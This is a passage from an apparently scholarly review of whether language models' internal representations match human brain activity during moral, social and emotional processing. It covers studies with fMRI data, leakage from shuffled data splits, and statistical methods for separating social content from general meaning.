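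Among the 29 people with usable ratings, those with more distinct patterns in this region also distinguished more sharply between intentional and accidental harm when rating the stories (a correlation of 0.6). In a fourth experiment, 16 autistic adults read the stories from the first experiment. Their patterns distinguished harmful acts from neutral ones, but not intentional harm from accidents.

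Koster-Hale and colleagues conclude that the right temporoparietal junction represents one input to judgements of wrongness, rather than wrongness itself. Their data support this because the region's patterns did not distinguish failed attempts to harm someone from innocent acts. Most people would say that trying to poison a friend is wrong even if the friend never drinks the poison. A language model could therefore match this region closely without matching anything as general as wrongness.

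Wasserman and colleagues applied RSA across the whole cortex and also included the purity stories. Harm stories evoked patterns similar to one another in the precuneus and both temporoparietal junctions. Purity stories did so in a broader set of regions, most strongly in the left inferior frontal gyrus. The researchers then tested which of 12 rated features could explain the similarities in the precuneus and the left inferior frontal gyrus. Harm to others and attention to minds were among the features that mattered in the precuneus, and disgust mattered in the frontal region. Wrongness was rated separately for the accidental and intentional versions of each story, and neither rating had a significant weight in either region. This was a weak test of wrongness, because each person read a mix of accidental and intentional versions, one per story, and neither set of ratings matches that mix.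 Still, the study shows how well other features can explain similarities between moral stories.

### Training models on moral brain data

Brown, Dungan and colleagues (2016) released brain recordings of 39 people as a public dataset, *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations*. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used it in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* to test whether training a language model on moral questions makes it better at predicting brain activity, and whether training it on brain activity makes it better at moral questions.

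Karpov and colleagues used four models from the BERT family, with between 108 million and 864 million parameters. These models classify text instead of holding conversations. The moral questions came from the "common sense" part of ETHICS, a benchmark on which a model must judge everyday actions. They added an output layer that predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions from the model's summary of a scenario. They fine-tuned some models on ETHICS, some on ETHICS and the brain data together, and some on one after the other, in a total of 450 training runs.

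They report brain scores, averaged over all layers, for three of the models:

| Fine-tuning | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v2-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| ETHICS | – | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| ETHICS and fMRI together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| ETHICS, then fMRI | – | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| fMRI, then ETHICS | – | – | 0.237 |

Only one of the eight fine-tuned versions scored higher than the original model, and its increase of 0.002 is negligible given standard deviations of around 0.1. Most of the decreases are also small relative to the standard deviations.

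Adding brain data to the training didn't reliably improve moral accuracy either. RoBERTa-large answered an average of 79.0% of the standard test questions correctly after training on ETHICS alone, and 80.6% when the training included brain data. BERT-large's average rose from 59.2% to 62.0%, but DeBERTa's fell from 64.1% to 52.9%, close to guessing. Results also varied widely between runs. DeBERTa reached 92.3% in the best of its three runs on ETHICS alone, but learned almost nothing in the other two. Differences of a few points between averages could therefore easily come from chance variation in training.

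Brain data may still be useful for training despite these failures. Policzer and colleagues improved a model's predictions of activity in the superior temporal sulcus using recordings of people watching three seasons of a sitcom. Sixty short stories provide much less data, even with dozens of readers, and Karpov and colleagues call for larger datasets on moral reasoning.

### Why the visual regions matter

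Before fine-tuning, DeBERTa reached a correlation of 0.271, which is higher than the best score that Caucheteux and colleagues found for GPT-2 and spoken stories. A reader could take this as a sign that DeBERTa already represented moral scenarios much as people do.

Karpov and colleagues compared scores across brain regions using Neurosynth maps for "moral", "theory of mind", "language" and "vision", with the visual regions as a control. They expected fine-tuning to raise scores in all but the visual regions. However, the models did no better in the other regions than in the visual ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not achieve what they wanted.

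This result changes how we should interpret every positive score in the table. People read the scenarios on a screen, so their visual cortex responded to how the text looked. Longer sentences cover more of the screen and require more eye movements. Embeddings also carry information about sentence length, which a regression can use to predict visual activity without any information about what the sentence means. Longer or harder sentences affect other regions too, because they take more effort to read. If embeddings predict "moral" regions only as well as visual ones, effects like these could account for both results.

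If the scores had been clearly higher in moral regions, this explanation would have been harder to defend. Even then, the match might have reflected information about people, emotions or stories in general, because those regions respond to much besides morality. The score of 0.271 shows that DeBERTa's embeddings carry some information related to brain activity during the task, but it gives no reason to think that the information is moral.

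The control is imperfect because Karpov and colleagues report no noise ceilings, and visual cortex often gives cleaner signals than regions further forward. For example, if the score were 0.2 in both regions but the ceiling were 0.6 in visual cortex and 0.3 in a moral region, the normalised scores would be 0.33 and 0.67. The model would then do better in the moral region.

Visual cortex may also carry a little information about wrongness. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues used recordings of 151 people in four groups to develop and test a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong someone will rate an act. When they rebuilt the pattern without the occipital lobe, which contains most of the visual cortex, its predictions still correlated with actual ratings at 0.71 in the training group and between 0.39 and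 0.54 in the other three. These correlations were close to those for the whole brain, so the visual contribution was small but probably not zero.

Either point could explain why a real moral match failed to stand out against the control. Neither provides evidence that there was one.

### GPT-2 and descriptions of character

Alcalá-López, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, scanned 30 people as they listened to definitions of 36 personality traits, such as "cruel", "loyal" and "lazy". After each definition, the listener imagined someone who behaved that way. Half of the traits were socially desirable and half undesirable. Independently of this, half involved emotion ("empathetic", "envious") and half did not ("sincere", "greedy").

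Social desirability is broader than moral approval because it also covers non-moral traits, such as being intelligent or boring. But a model that can't distinguish desirable from undesirable character is unlikely to be much use for predicting moral judgement.

The researchers gave the same definitions to a Spanish version of GPT-2 and recorded its internal state at the eighth layer. They trained a classifier on all but two of the definitions, tested it on those two, and repeated this for other pairs. They measured success with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random example of one category than to a random example of the other. The AUC was 0.74 for whether a trait involved emotion and 0.62 for whether it was desirable, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

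In the brain, the order was reversed. Classifiers could recover both properties from activity in many regions, but wherever their accuracy differed significantly between the two, it was higher for desirability. The listeners' ratings also differed more on desirability. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated desirable traits 69 points more desirable than undesirable ones, but emotional traits only 23 points more emotional than the rest.

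GPT-2's features therefore seemed to reflect emotion more strongly, while the listeners' brain responses more strongly reflected whether a person was likeable. Vocabulary may explain part of this difference, because the definitions of emotional traits mention emotions explicitly, whereas desirability often depends on how the words combine. For example, "She forgives no one" and "She tends to forgive offenses" share a verb but describe opposite characters. However, the gap between GPT-2's two scores is uncertain, because both varied greatly depending on which pair of definitions was left out.

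The researchers also used RSA to compare GPT-2 with the brain. The pattern of similarities in GPT-2 matched the patterns in the upper and front parts of the temporal lobes, including areas around the primary auditory cortex. It did not significantly match those in the medial prefrontal cortex or the precuneus, where classifiers had recovered desirability. Since people heard the definitions, the match in auditory areas could reflect the sound of the words. Alcalá-López and colleagues suggest that the match reflects language and some social content, and that GPT-2 lacks the personal experience people draw on when they imagine someone.

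A second version of the analysis first fitted a regression from GPT-2's features to brain activity, and it came closer to the noise ceiling. But the regression was trained on 29 people and tested on the thirtieth, with the same 36 definitions in both sets. It could therefore learn the average response to each definition and reproduce it for the thirtieth person. Almost any features that distinguish the definitions could do this, so the better result is stronger evidence that the listeners responded alike than that GPT-2's features match brain activity.

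### Newer comparisons are scarce

Of the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, only one used data on moral judgement, and it came from the same project as the paper by Karpov and colleagues.

The closest newer comparison is a preprint, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Classifiers could identify which foundation a text concerned from the internal activity of several mid-sized language models, most easily in the middle layers. In RSA, these layers matched brain activity best in the posterior cingulate cortex, next to the precuneus. They also predicted how wrong people judged the acts to be. The preprint presents these results as evidence of "a shared computational substrate for moral evaluation".

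The data may not support that conclusion, because stories about different foundations also have different subjects. Unfairness tends to involve money, exams or queues, while impurity tends to involve bodies and food. If a model and a brain region both grouped the stories by subject, they would appear to share a grouping by foundation, even if neither represented wrongdoing. Predicting wrongness ratings is a more relevant test, but a model could do this from the presence of blood or weapons in a story.

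Brain research on moral foundations offers better material for such a comparison. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged moral violations and breaches of convention. The moral violations produced more activity in theory-of-mind regions. UC Santa Barbara, where the lead author did the work, reports that a classifier could also identify from brain activity which foundation a person was judging. The study did not include a language model, but its conventional violations are a useful control that the stories used by Karpov and colleagues lack.

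### Separating wrongness from wording

A more informative test would use RSA with stories written for the purpose. It would include pairs that share nearly all their words but differ greatly in wrongness, and pairs that use different words but are equally wrong. For example, in one story you give your cousin a cake that contains peanuts, and in another you read out a letter at a party. Each story would have a version in which you knew about the cousin's allergy, or knew the letter was private, and a version in which you didn't. People would rate the stories to confirm that the two knowing versions are about equally wrong.

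| Pair of stories | Wording | Wrongness | Distance if only wording counts | Distance if only wrongness counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake (knew) and cake (no idea) | Almost the same | Very different | Small | Large |
| Cake (knew) and letter (knew) | Different | Equal | Large | Small |
| Cake (knew) and letter (no idea) | Different | Very different | Large | Large |

A brain region or a model will probably respond to both wrongness and subject, so the first two rows alone could mislead. A region might represent wrongness well and still place the two cake stories close together because both involve a cousin and a cake. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer. Both pair a cake with a letter, so if distances are reliably larger in the third row, the difference in subject can't explain it.

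Koster-Hale and colleagues found that brain responses to intentional harms resembled each other more than they resembled responses to accidents. The same comparison could be made with a language model's embeddings of their stories, without new scans. But the result would be ambiguous, because in those stories the wrong acts are also the ones done knowingly. Two stories may have similar embeddings simply because both contain the phrase "you definitely knew".

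Further versions can break this link. In one, you definitely knew that your cousin loves peanuts, so the act involves knowledge but no wrong. In another, you believe that your cousin is allergic and bake the cake to make him ill, but he isn't allergic. That act is wrong although it harms nobody, and it would test whether activity in a region that does not respond to failed attempts tracks wrongness at all. An accident that nobody caused, such as a shelf falling on your cousin, would add a case of harm without a wrongdoer.

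Even with carefully chosen stories, the researchers should measure how much of the match between model and brain comes from wording. They can calculate a distance for every pair of stories in the brain region (b), in the model (m) and in plain vocabulary (w). The partial correlation between brain and model, with vocabulary held constant, is

r(b,m | w) = (r(b,m) − r(b,w) × r(m,w)) / √((1 − r(b,w)²)(1 − r(m,w)²)).

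Here r(b,m) is the ordinary correlation between the brain's distances and the model's, and the other two correlations are defined the same way. Suppose r(b,m) is 0.30, which would be an impressive match. If r(b,w) is 0.40 and r(m,w) is 0.70, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02, and the partial correlation is only 0.03. Shared words would then account for nearly all of the apparent agreement about morality.

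If a clear correlation remained, the next step would be to control for other things that vary with wrongness, such as harm, disgust, unpleasantness and the character's knowledge, and then for the wrongness ratings themselves. If adding the ratings sharply reduced the remaining correlation, wrongness would be a good explanation for it, but if the correlation hardly changed, it would reflect something else. The ratings should come from the person in the scanner, because people disagree about how far ignorance excuses an act, and an average would hide those differences.

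Two versions of a story may differ by only a few words in fifty, so an embedding averaged over the whole text would barely change. Researchers should instead use the model's state at the end of the story, after the decisive words. Each person would also need to read both versions so that their brain responses could be compared directly. Nobody did in the existing dataset, because memory of the first version would affect the second reading. Separate sessions, with the order varied between people, would reduce that problem. Researchers should again use visual regions as a control, this time with noise ceilings.

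The set should also include violations of non-moral rules, such as an illegal chess move. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared moral judgements with judgements by other standards in 14 models and found that the same attention heads contributed about equally to both. If a model's embeddings and a brain region's responses were both as similar for an illegal chess move and a poisoning as for two cruel acts, their agreement would reflect rule-breaking in general.

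## Could a model predict the brain without sharing its representations?

In the moral studies, embeddings predicted activity in visual regions about as well as in regions linked to morality, possibly because activity in both depends on sentence length. Length is one of several mundane properties of an experiment that can raise a brain score on any topic. A model can therefore predict brain activity without representing a story the way a brain does.

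Researchers disagree about how often models predict the brain without sharing its representations. In a few small but widely used datasets, simple features account for most of what language models predict. Trained models do better in larger datasets with stricter tests, but it is still unclear why.

### How shuffled data leak the answer

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The best was GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and in one dataset it seemed to explain all the explainable variance. But they had split the data into training and test sets at random. In the main dataset, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both sets.

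This is a problem because brain recordings made close together in time tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. The property is called temporal autocorrelation. Suppose a voxel gives these responses to four passages, and the third sentence of each is held out for testing:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (test) | Sentence 4 | Prediction for sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
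| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is the average of the other three responses in the same passage. It uses no information about the words, yet its correlation with the true responses is 0.96. Holding out the whole of passage D removes this advantage, because the training data then contain nothing from D and the best available guess for all four of its sentences is the average of the other passages, 5.4.

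Weak autocorrelation is enough to matter. Take a signal in which each value depends only on the previous one plus fresh noise, and let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring values. If both neighbours of a test value are in the training set, the best linear guess from them correlates with the true value at

√(2ρ² / (1 + ρ²)).

With ρ at only 0.15, this is 0.21, about as high as many published brain scores.

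In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a feature that works like the passage averages in the table. They gave every sentence its own column of numbers, then blurred the columns so that neighbouring sentences in a passage had similar values and sentences from different passages had nothing in common. With shuffled data, this feature beat GPT2-XL in both experiments of the passage dataset. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

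Some of that variance may still be linguistic, since sentences in the same passage share a topic. But a shuffled test can't separate the effects of topic and timing.

Shuffling can also change which layers of a model look most like the brain. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled data, whereas its middle layers scored best when the researchers held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Using the same dataset, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* that a score of about 0.35 fell to about 0.10 when they split the data by passage. They note that part of the drop may occur because responses to unfamiliar topics are harder to predict.

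The mistake is not typical of the field. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, identified eight studies that shuffled their data, most of them using the same recordings as Schrimpf. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one shuffled its data. The story-listening studies from Antonello and Huth's laboratory, for example, test their models on a story they did not use for fitting. However, the study that linked EmoNet to the amygdala split the moments of a film at random, so its scores are open to the same objection.

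### Scores from models that have learned nothing

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained models, whose weights are still random, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer design, which nearly all current language models use, might make a network's computations more brain-like even before training.

Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Even with random weights, GPT2-XL carries information about a sentence's length and its position in a passage. One step in the model's first layer shifts the average of its values from zero to slightly above zero. When researchers sum the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, this small excess adds up, so longer sentences get larger totals. The model also adds a different list of numbers at each position in the text. These lists are random before training but the same for every passage, so the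 opening sentences of different passages have somewhat similar embeddings.

Sentence length and position together accounted for 98% of the variance that the untrained model explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. Adding the untrained model to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction for the number of tests.

The trained model does contribute something, though less than its score suggests. The table gives the percentage of variance that different features explained when the researchers held out whole passages:

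| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The above plus static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The above plus word senses and grammar | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| All of the above together | 3.19% | 4.49% |

A static word embedding gives a word the same numbers in every context, so it doesn't distinguish "left" after a quarrel from "left" in a set of directions. In the second experiment, length, position and static embeddings predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

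To measure how far two sets of features explain the same variance, the researchers calculated

overlap = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model).

Suppose the language model alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features alone explain 3%, and both together explain 4.5%. The model adds 1.5 points to what the simple features explain, so the overlap, the share of the model's explained variance that the simple features also explain, is 1 − 1.5/4, or 62.5%.

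Hadidi and colleagues used this measure on all three of Schrimpf's datasets. In the passage dataset, position, the number of words and static embeddings together overlapped with GPT2-XL by more than 85%. Position and the number of words alone overlapped with it by more than 80% in one of the remaining datasets and nearly 100% in the other. Three other models, including one from the Llama 3.2 family, gave similar results.

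These features are not all trivial. Static embeddings encode word meanings, so an overlap with them suggests that word meaning matters to the prediction and context adds little. Even a word's position in the sentence can reflect comprehension. In one of the three datasets, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

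### What a flexible regression can find

GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers per layer, far more than the 384 sentences in the larger experiment of the passage dataset. Testing on new passages can reveal weights that fit only noise, but it doesn't rule out predictions based on a property that recurs in the new passages. If longer sentences raise a voxel's response in both sets, the regression can find a combination of the 1,600 numbers that tracks length, and that combination will also predict the voxel's response to the new passages.

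The regression can also hide large differences between models. Let X be a table of one model's features, and suppose a second model's features are XA, where A is a reversible mixing and stretching of the columns. If weights b work for the first model, then weights A⁻¹b give the second model identical predictions, because

(XA)(A⁻¹b) = Xb.

One model might devote most of its activity to whether a story involves food and very little to whether someone did wrong, while the other does the reverse. Ordinary regression would give them the same score in every voxel. (Ridge regression might not, because of its penalty on large weights.)

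Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a flexible fit can identify the right model when the answer is known. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from each fitted model and checked which model fitted those judgements best. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the judgements. Their test used behaviour and vision models, but encoding models of the brain rely on the same kind of linear fitting.

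### Features that are useful for everything

A regression can only use information that the embeddings contain. Antonello and Huth argue that language models contain so much information that helps predict brain activity because some features are useful for many purposes. They measured this general usefulness by compressing the information needed to reproduce each of their 97 sets of features into 20 numbers, then testing how well those numbers could reproduce the other sets. This measure had a correlation of 0.86 with brain scores, about the same as the correlation for next-word prediction. The ability to reproduce features from the English-to-German translation system had a correlation of 0.78 with brain scores.

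They also compared layers within GPT-2 Small. Its last layer, the twelfth, is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth predicted brain activity better. If some part of the brain mainly represented upcoming words, the last layer should explain variance in its activity that the ninth does not. But the last layer explained no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex.

They object to concluding that the brain has every notable property of the model that fits best. This doesn't follow, even though a model with a feature the brain encodes should fit better than an otherwise identical model without it. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, applies similar caution to studies in which brain activity seems to encode a word before the listener hears it. Words that occur together are related, so activity that reflects only the earlier words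 can also carry information about the next one.

A model that never processes text can still predict brain activity well. In *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025), researchers gave vision models images that matched sentences people had read in a scanner. The vision models' embeddings of the images sometimes predicted activity in the language network better than some language models' embeddings of the sentences. Predictions improved with more images per sentence. Because the images and sentences shared meaning, this result supports the idea that models and the brain represent similar content, but it weakens the case that they process language in similar ways.

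### Two strict audits from 2026

One response to these problems is to compare models with deliberately meaningless features. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?: Prediction Scores Are Not Enough* (Jia, 2026) did this with six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. The data, none of it fMRI, came from electrodes inside or on the brain during films and a podcast, and from magnetic recordings outside the head during stories.

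The controls included random numbers with the same autocorrelation as the real features, features from text with its words shuffled, and real features shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the speech. To pass, a model had to meet four conditions:

- It had to predict brain activity better than simple features and better than the strongest control.
- Its pattern of scores across recording sites had to resemble the pattern of relationships among those sites.
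- Removing one kind of information, such as grammatical boundaries, had to harm the matching predictions more than others.
- The match had to be large relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

Jia evaluated 146 combinations of model, dataset and type of information, and none met any of the four conditions. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, the language model beat the simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons, but a control did at least as well in all 196.

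A test this strict can also reject real matches, because random error can easily hide a small real advantage. If eight controls and a language model all have the same true score, with independent errors of the same size, the best control will beat the controls' average by about 1.4 standard deviations through luck alone, and the language model will come first only one time in nine.

Jia checked the method by using brain recordings in place of a model. In the film dataset, recordings from one session passed the test of patterns across sites when compared with recordings from another session. But in the podcast dataset, one person's recordings did not reliably pass the test when used as a model of another person's, so a language model's failure on that dataset is weak evidence that its representations differ from the brain's.

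Six weeks later, Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, returned to the same three datasets with eight models and a more graded question. A feature set is "information-bearing" if it predicts new brain data at all or improves on simple features. It has a "model-specific" advantage only if it also beats the matched controls. This time, 67 of 432 combinations met the rule for a model-specific advantage:

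| Recordings | Combinations that passed | Average raw correlation | Average difference from the best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (10 people) | 38 of 144 | 0.006 | −0.067 |
| Podcast (8 people) | 29 of 144 | 0.003 | −0.044 |
| Stories, magnetic recordings (11 people) | 0 of 144 | 0.000 | −0.063 |

The average person's data therefore showed no advantage for the real features. The bias towards the luckiest control can't fully explain this, because four of the five control types that Jia compared separately also did at least as well as the language models on average.

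The raw correlations are a bigger reason for caution. They were close to zero in all three datasets, and only 5,541 of 11,232 individual scores were positive, about what chance would give. Jia describes positive prediction as widespread, but the models seem to have barely predicted the recordings. The audits are good evidence that a positive score can be easy to get, but weak evidence about fMRI studies with scores of 0.2 on a held-out story, because the audits had no comparable scores for the controls to explain. The two papers also share an author, datasets and much of their method, so they don't independently confirm each other.

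### The case for a real match

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with long spoken stories, reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper. In *Open reviews* (2025), he agrees that shuffling undermined the results they examined but warns against dismissing the whole field. The three datasets are small, and two use short passages or isolated sentences, which may give language models little chance to use context. He notes that other researchers found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI data from about 100 people, with properly separated test data.

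Hadidi and colleagues make similar qualifications. In their analysis, GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity when they held out whole passages, and models that use context did consistently better than static embeddings. In the passage dataset, GPT2-XL also did significantly better than the combined simple features with two of the three ways of extracting its embeddings, but its additional contribution reached significance in only about 3% of voxels. Noise and small samples may also have put a model with so many features at a disadvantage.

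In *How well do language models describe the brain?*, Fodor (2025) reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 people in total. He split the stories into sentences to reduce the effect of autocorrelation, then used both encoding models and RSA. Every model, including older ones with static embeddings, correlated with every dataset. Language models usually did better than the older models, but the difference was modest and varied between datasets. The two methods generally agreed on which models fitted best, so the flexibility of regression alone probably doesn't explain the ranking.

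*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Models from the BERT family predicted activity in similar regions in all three languages. Their context-sensitive embeddings explained some variance that static ones did not, but were not consistently better overall. Prediction scores changed little from layer to layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's successive layers correspond to successive stages in the brain.

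Other results make it unlikely that the regression succeeds just by searching through a huge number of features. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) still found a match after reducing the number of dimensions, and only for models trained on human language. Lepori and colleagues found that predictions of the language network relied mainly on the 128 most general sparse features, 0.4% of the total. This fits Antonello and Huth's account, in which broadly useful features explain most of the predictive success.

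A more ambitious reply is that language models need brain-like representations to work well. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to model the same text. The models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But if brain activity correlates with general features of language, this training would also damage the models' information about those features. The models could then do worse because they had lost that information, whether or not the brain organises it in the same way.

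### Which claims survive?

Evidence still supports the claim that trained language models carry information related to brain activity, at least in fMRI studies that test on separate stories or passages. The datasets that inspired the claim that an untrained transformer is already brain-like do not support it. In larger datasets, models that are better at predicting the next word often predict brain activity better too, but this is weak evidence that the brain learns by predicting words.

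Whether models and brains share representations depends on what "share" means. They share something real if both carry information about word meaning that a linear formula can recover from each. Antonello and Huth's argument doesn't rule this out, since brains and models may have arrived at some of the same useful features. But a brain score can't establish the stronger claim that both systems organise the information alike, giving the same distinctions the same prominence. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of vision, tested whether a model that matches one brain region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarities to other regions. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with nearly equal ordinary scores performed very differently on this test.

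Some results on social, emotional and moral content are much better protected than others against simpler explanations. Word count and position in a passage cannot easily explain the "people-centred" profile, because the sentences behind it all had the same number of words and came in a mixed order. The moral stories lacked that protection because they varied in wording and each went from background to intention in a fixed order.

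## Can social and emotional content be separated from general meaning?

Even a well-controlled fit in a social brain region does not show which part of a text's meaning produced it. Texts about people differ from other texts in vocabulary, topic and concreteness. "Mara thinks the shop is open" contains a name, a verb of thinking and a building, whereas "The river rises in spring" describes a landscape. An embedding reflects all these differences, so it may predict activity in the temporoparietal junction because it encodes Mara's thoughts or because it encodes some other aspect of meaning common in sentences about people.

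Researchers try to separate social and emotional content from general meaning statistically. They describe the same stimuli with one set of features for general meaning and another for social or emotional content, then measure how much each set contributes to predicting brain activity. In one study, emotion labels improved on a coarse description of what pictures showed. In another, social ratings added nothing detectable to a detailed description of films. Both results are hard to interpret because the two sets of features overlap heavily and social content may itself be part of meaning.

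### Variance that either set can explain

Variance partitioning compares regressions with and without each set of features. Suppose three regressions explain these shares of a voxel's variance on new data:

| Features in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| General semantics | 9% |
| Social features | 6% |
| Both together | 10% |

Adding the social features to the semantic ones raises the total from 9% to 10%, so the social features uniquely explain 1%. Adding the semantic features to the social ones raises it from 6% to 10%, so semantics uniquely explains 4%. The other 5% is shared, which means that either set can predict it alone:

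shared = R²(semantics) + R²(social) − R²(both) = 9 + 6 − 10 = 5.

These scores can't show which set of features accounts for the shared 5%. If nearly all the conversations in a story happen in kitchens, a voxel that responds to conversation and a voxel that responds to kitchens will have nearly the same time course. Embeddings can then predict both voxels from words like "kettle", and social ratings can predict both from the conversations. To tell the voxels apart, researchers would need a story with some kitchen scenes without conversation, or some conversations outside kitchens.

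So the social features might account for anything from 1% to 6%. A unique share, such as the one McMahon and colleagues found for communication in the STS, is usually a cautious minimum estimate.

A feature's unique share of variance isn't always a minimum estimate of its contribution, though. Suppose a voxel responds only to how frightening a sentence is. Feature A is the sum of frighteningness and sentence length, which are unrelated and vary equally. Feature B is length alone. A explains 50% of the voxel's variance and B explains none, but together they explain all of it, because A minus B is frighteningness. Length therefore gets a unique share of 50% even though the voxel doesn't respond to it, and the "shared" variance comes out at −50%. Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that it can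 inflate estimates of unique variance.

### A separate penalty for each set

Researchers can also put both sets into one regression and look at how much it uses each. Ordinary ridge regression does this badly when the sets differ in size. Suppose one social rating and 99 embedding numbers all carry the same signal. The penalty on squared weights is lowest when the regression spreads the weight evenly over all 100, so the social rating gets 1% of it. Feghhi and colleagues used banded ridge regression for this reason, which gives each set its own penalty:

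b* = argmin_b ( ‖y − X₁b₁ − X₂b₂‖² + λ₁‖b₁‖² + λ₂‖b₂‖² )

Here X₁ and b₁ are the semantic features and their weights, and X₂ and b₂ are the social features and their weights. Researchers choose λ₁ and λ₂ by trying different values, as they do for the single λ in ordinary ridge regression. If a set of features doesn't improve the predictions, this process gives it a very large λ, which shrinks its weights almost to zero.

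Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed in simulations that the method also drops redundant feature sets. This is good for prediction but can be misleading about what a voxel responds to. If embeddings and social ratings carry the same information, and the embeddings measure it with slightly less noise, the regression may keep the embeddings and discard the ratings, even in a voxel that responds only to social content. If the two sets are identical, the split between them can depend on incidental details, such as where the search for the best penalties started.

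Researchers often divide the credit with a formula called the product measure:

share of set j = Σ ŷⱼ(2y − ŷ) / Σ y²

The sums run over time points, y is the measured response (with mean zero), ŷ is the full prediction, and ŷⱼ is the part of the prediction that comes from set j. The shares add up to the R² of the whole regression. The product measure needs only this one regression, which is convenient with many sets. Dupré la Tour and colleagues had 22, and variance partitioning would have needed more than four million regressions. But the product measure has no category for shared variance. It divides the 5% from the example between semantics and social features according to the fitted weights, and a share can be negative.

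### Removing one set first

Residualisation removes one set of features before testing the other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a version in which researchers use the first set to predict both the second set and the brain responses, subtract those predictions, and fit a regression to what is left.

When researchers remove one set of features first, they also remove all the variance it shares with the other set. In the example, removing semantics first leaves the social features with about 1%, while removing the social features first leaves semantics with about 4%. Researchers can also residualise several social features against one another. *Naturalistic fMRI Mapping Reveals Superior Temporal Sulcus as the Hub* reports that all eight social features of a set of film clips were associated with posterior STS activity before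 this step, but only five or six were afterwards.

Residualisation can also remove too little of a confound's influence. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02, as it should, after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which followed the temperature only roughly, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times using these ratings, ice cream sales appeared to have their own link with swimming pool deaths 92% of the time.

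An embedding measures a story's meaning imperfectly, so social features may improve predictions of brain activity just by filling in general meaning that the embedding missed. Noise in the social ratings can also hide a real effect, since unreliable ratings will add little to the prediction even in a region that responds strongly to social content. Variance partitioning and banded ridge regression have the same problem, because they can only control for what the features measure.

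Collecting more data won't remove the confounding left over when measures are unreliable. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, with 30,000 observations and true correlations of only 0.2, researchers would wrongly find a unique effect 76% of the time if the measures had a reliability of 0.4, and 25% of the time at 0.8, compared with an intended error rate of 5%. A larger sample makes it easier to detect the leftover confounding and mistake it for a unique effect.

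### What a picture shows and how it feels

In *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, Abdel-Ghaffar, Huth and colleagues (2024) tried to separate emotional content from general meaning using human labels instead of a language model. Six participants each viewed 1,620 emotional pictures, for one second at a time, over six two-hour scanning sessions. Other people sorted the pictures into 21 categories, while each participant rated every picture as negative, neutral or positive, and as high or low in arousal. The emotional features therefore reflected the judgments of the person being scanned, unlike those in the emotion studies described earlier.

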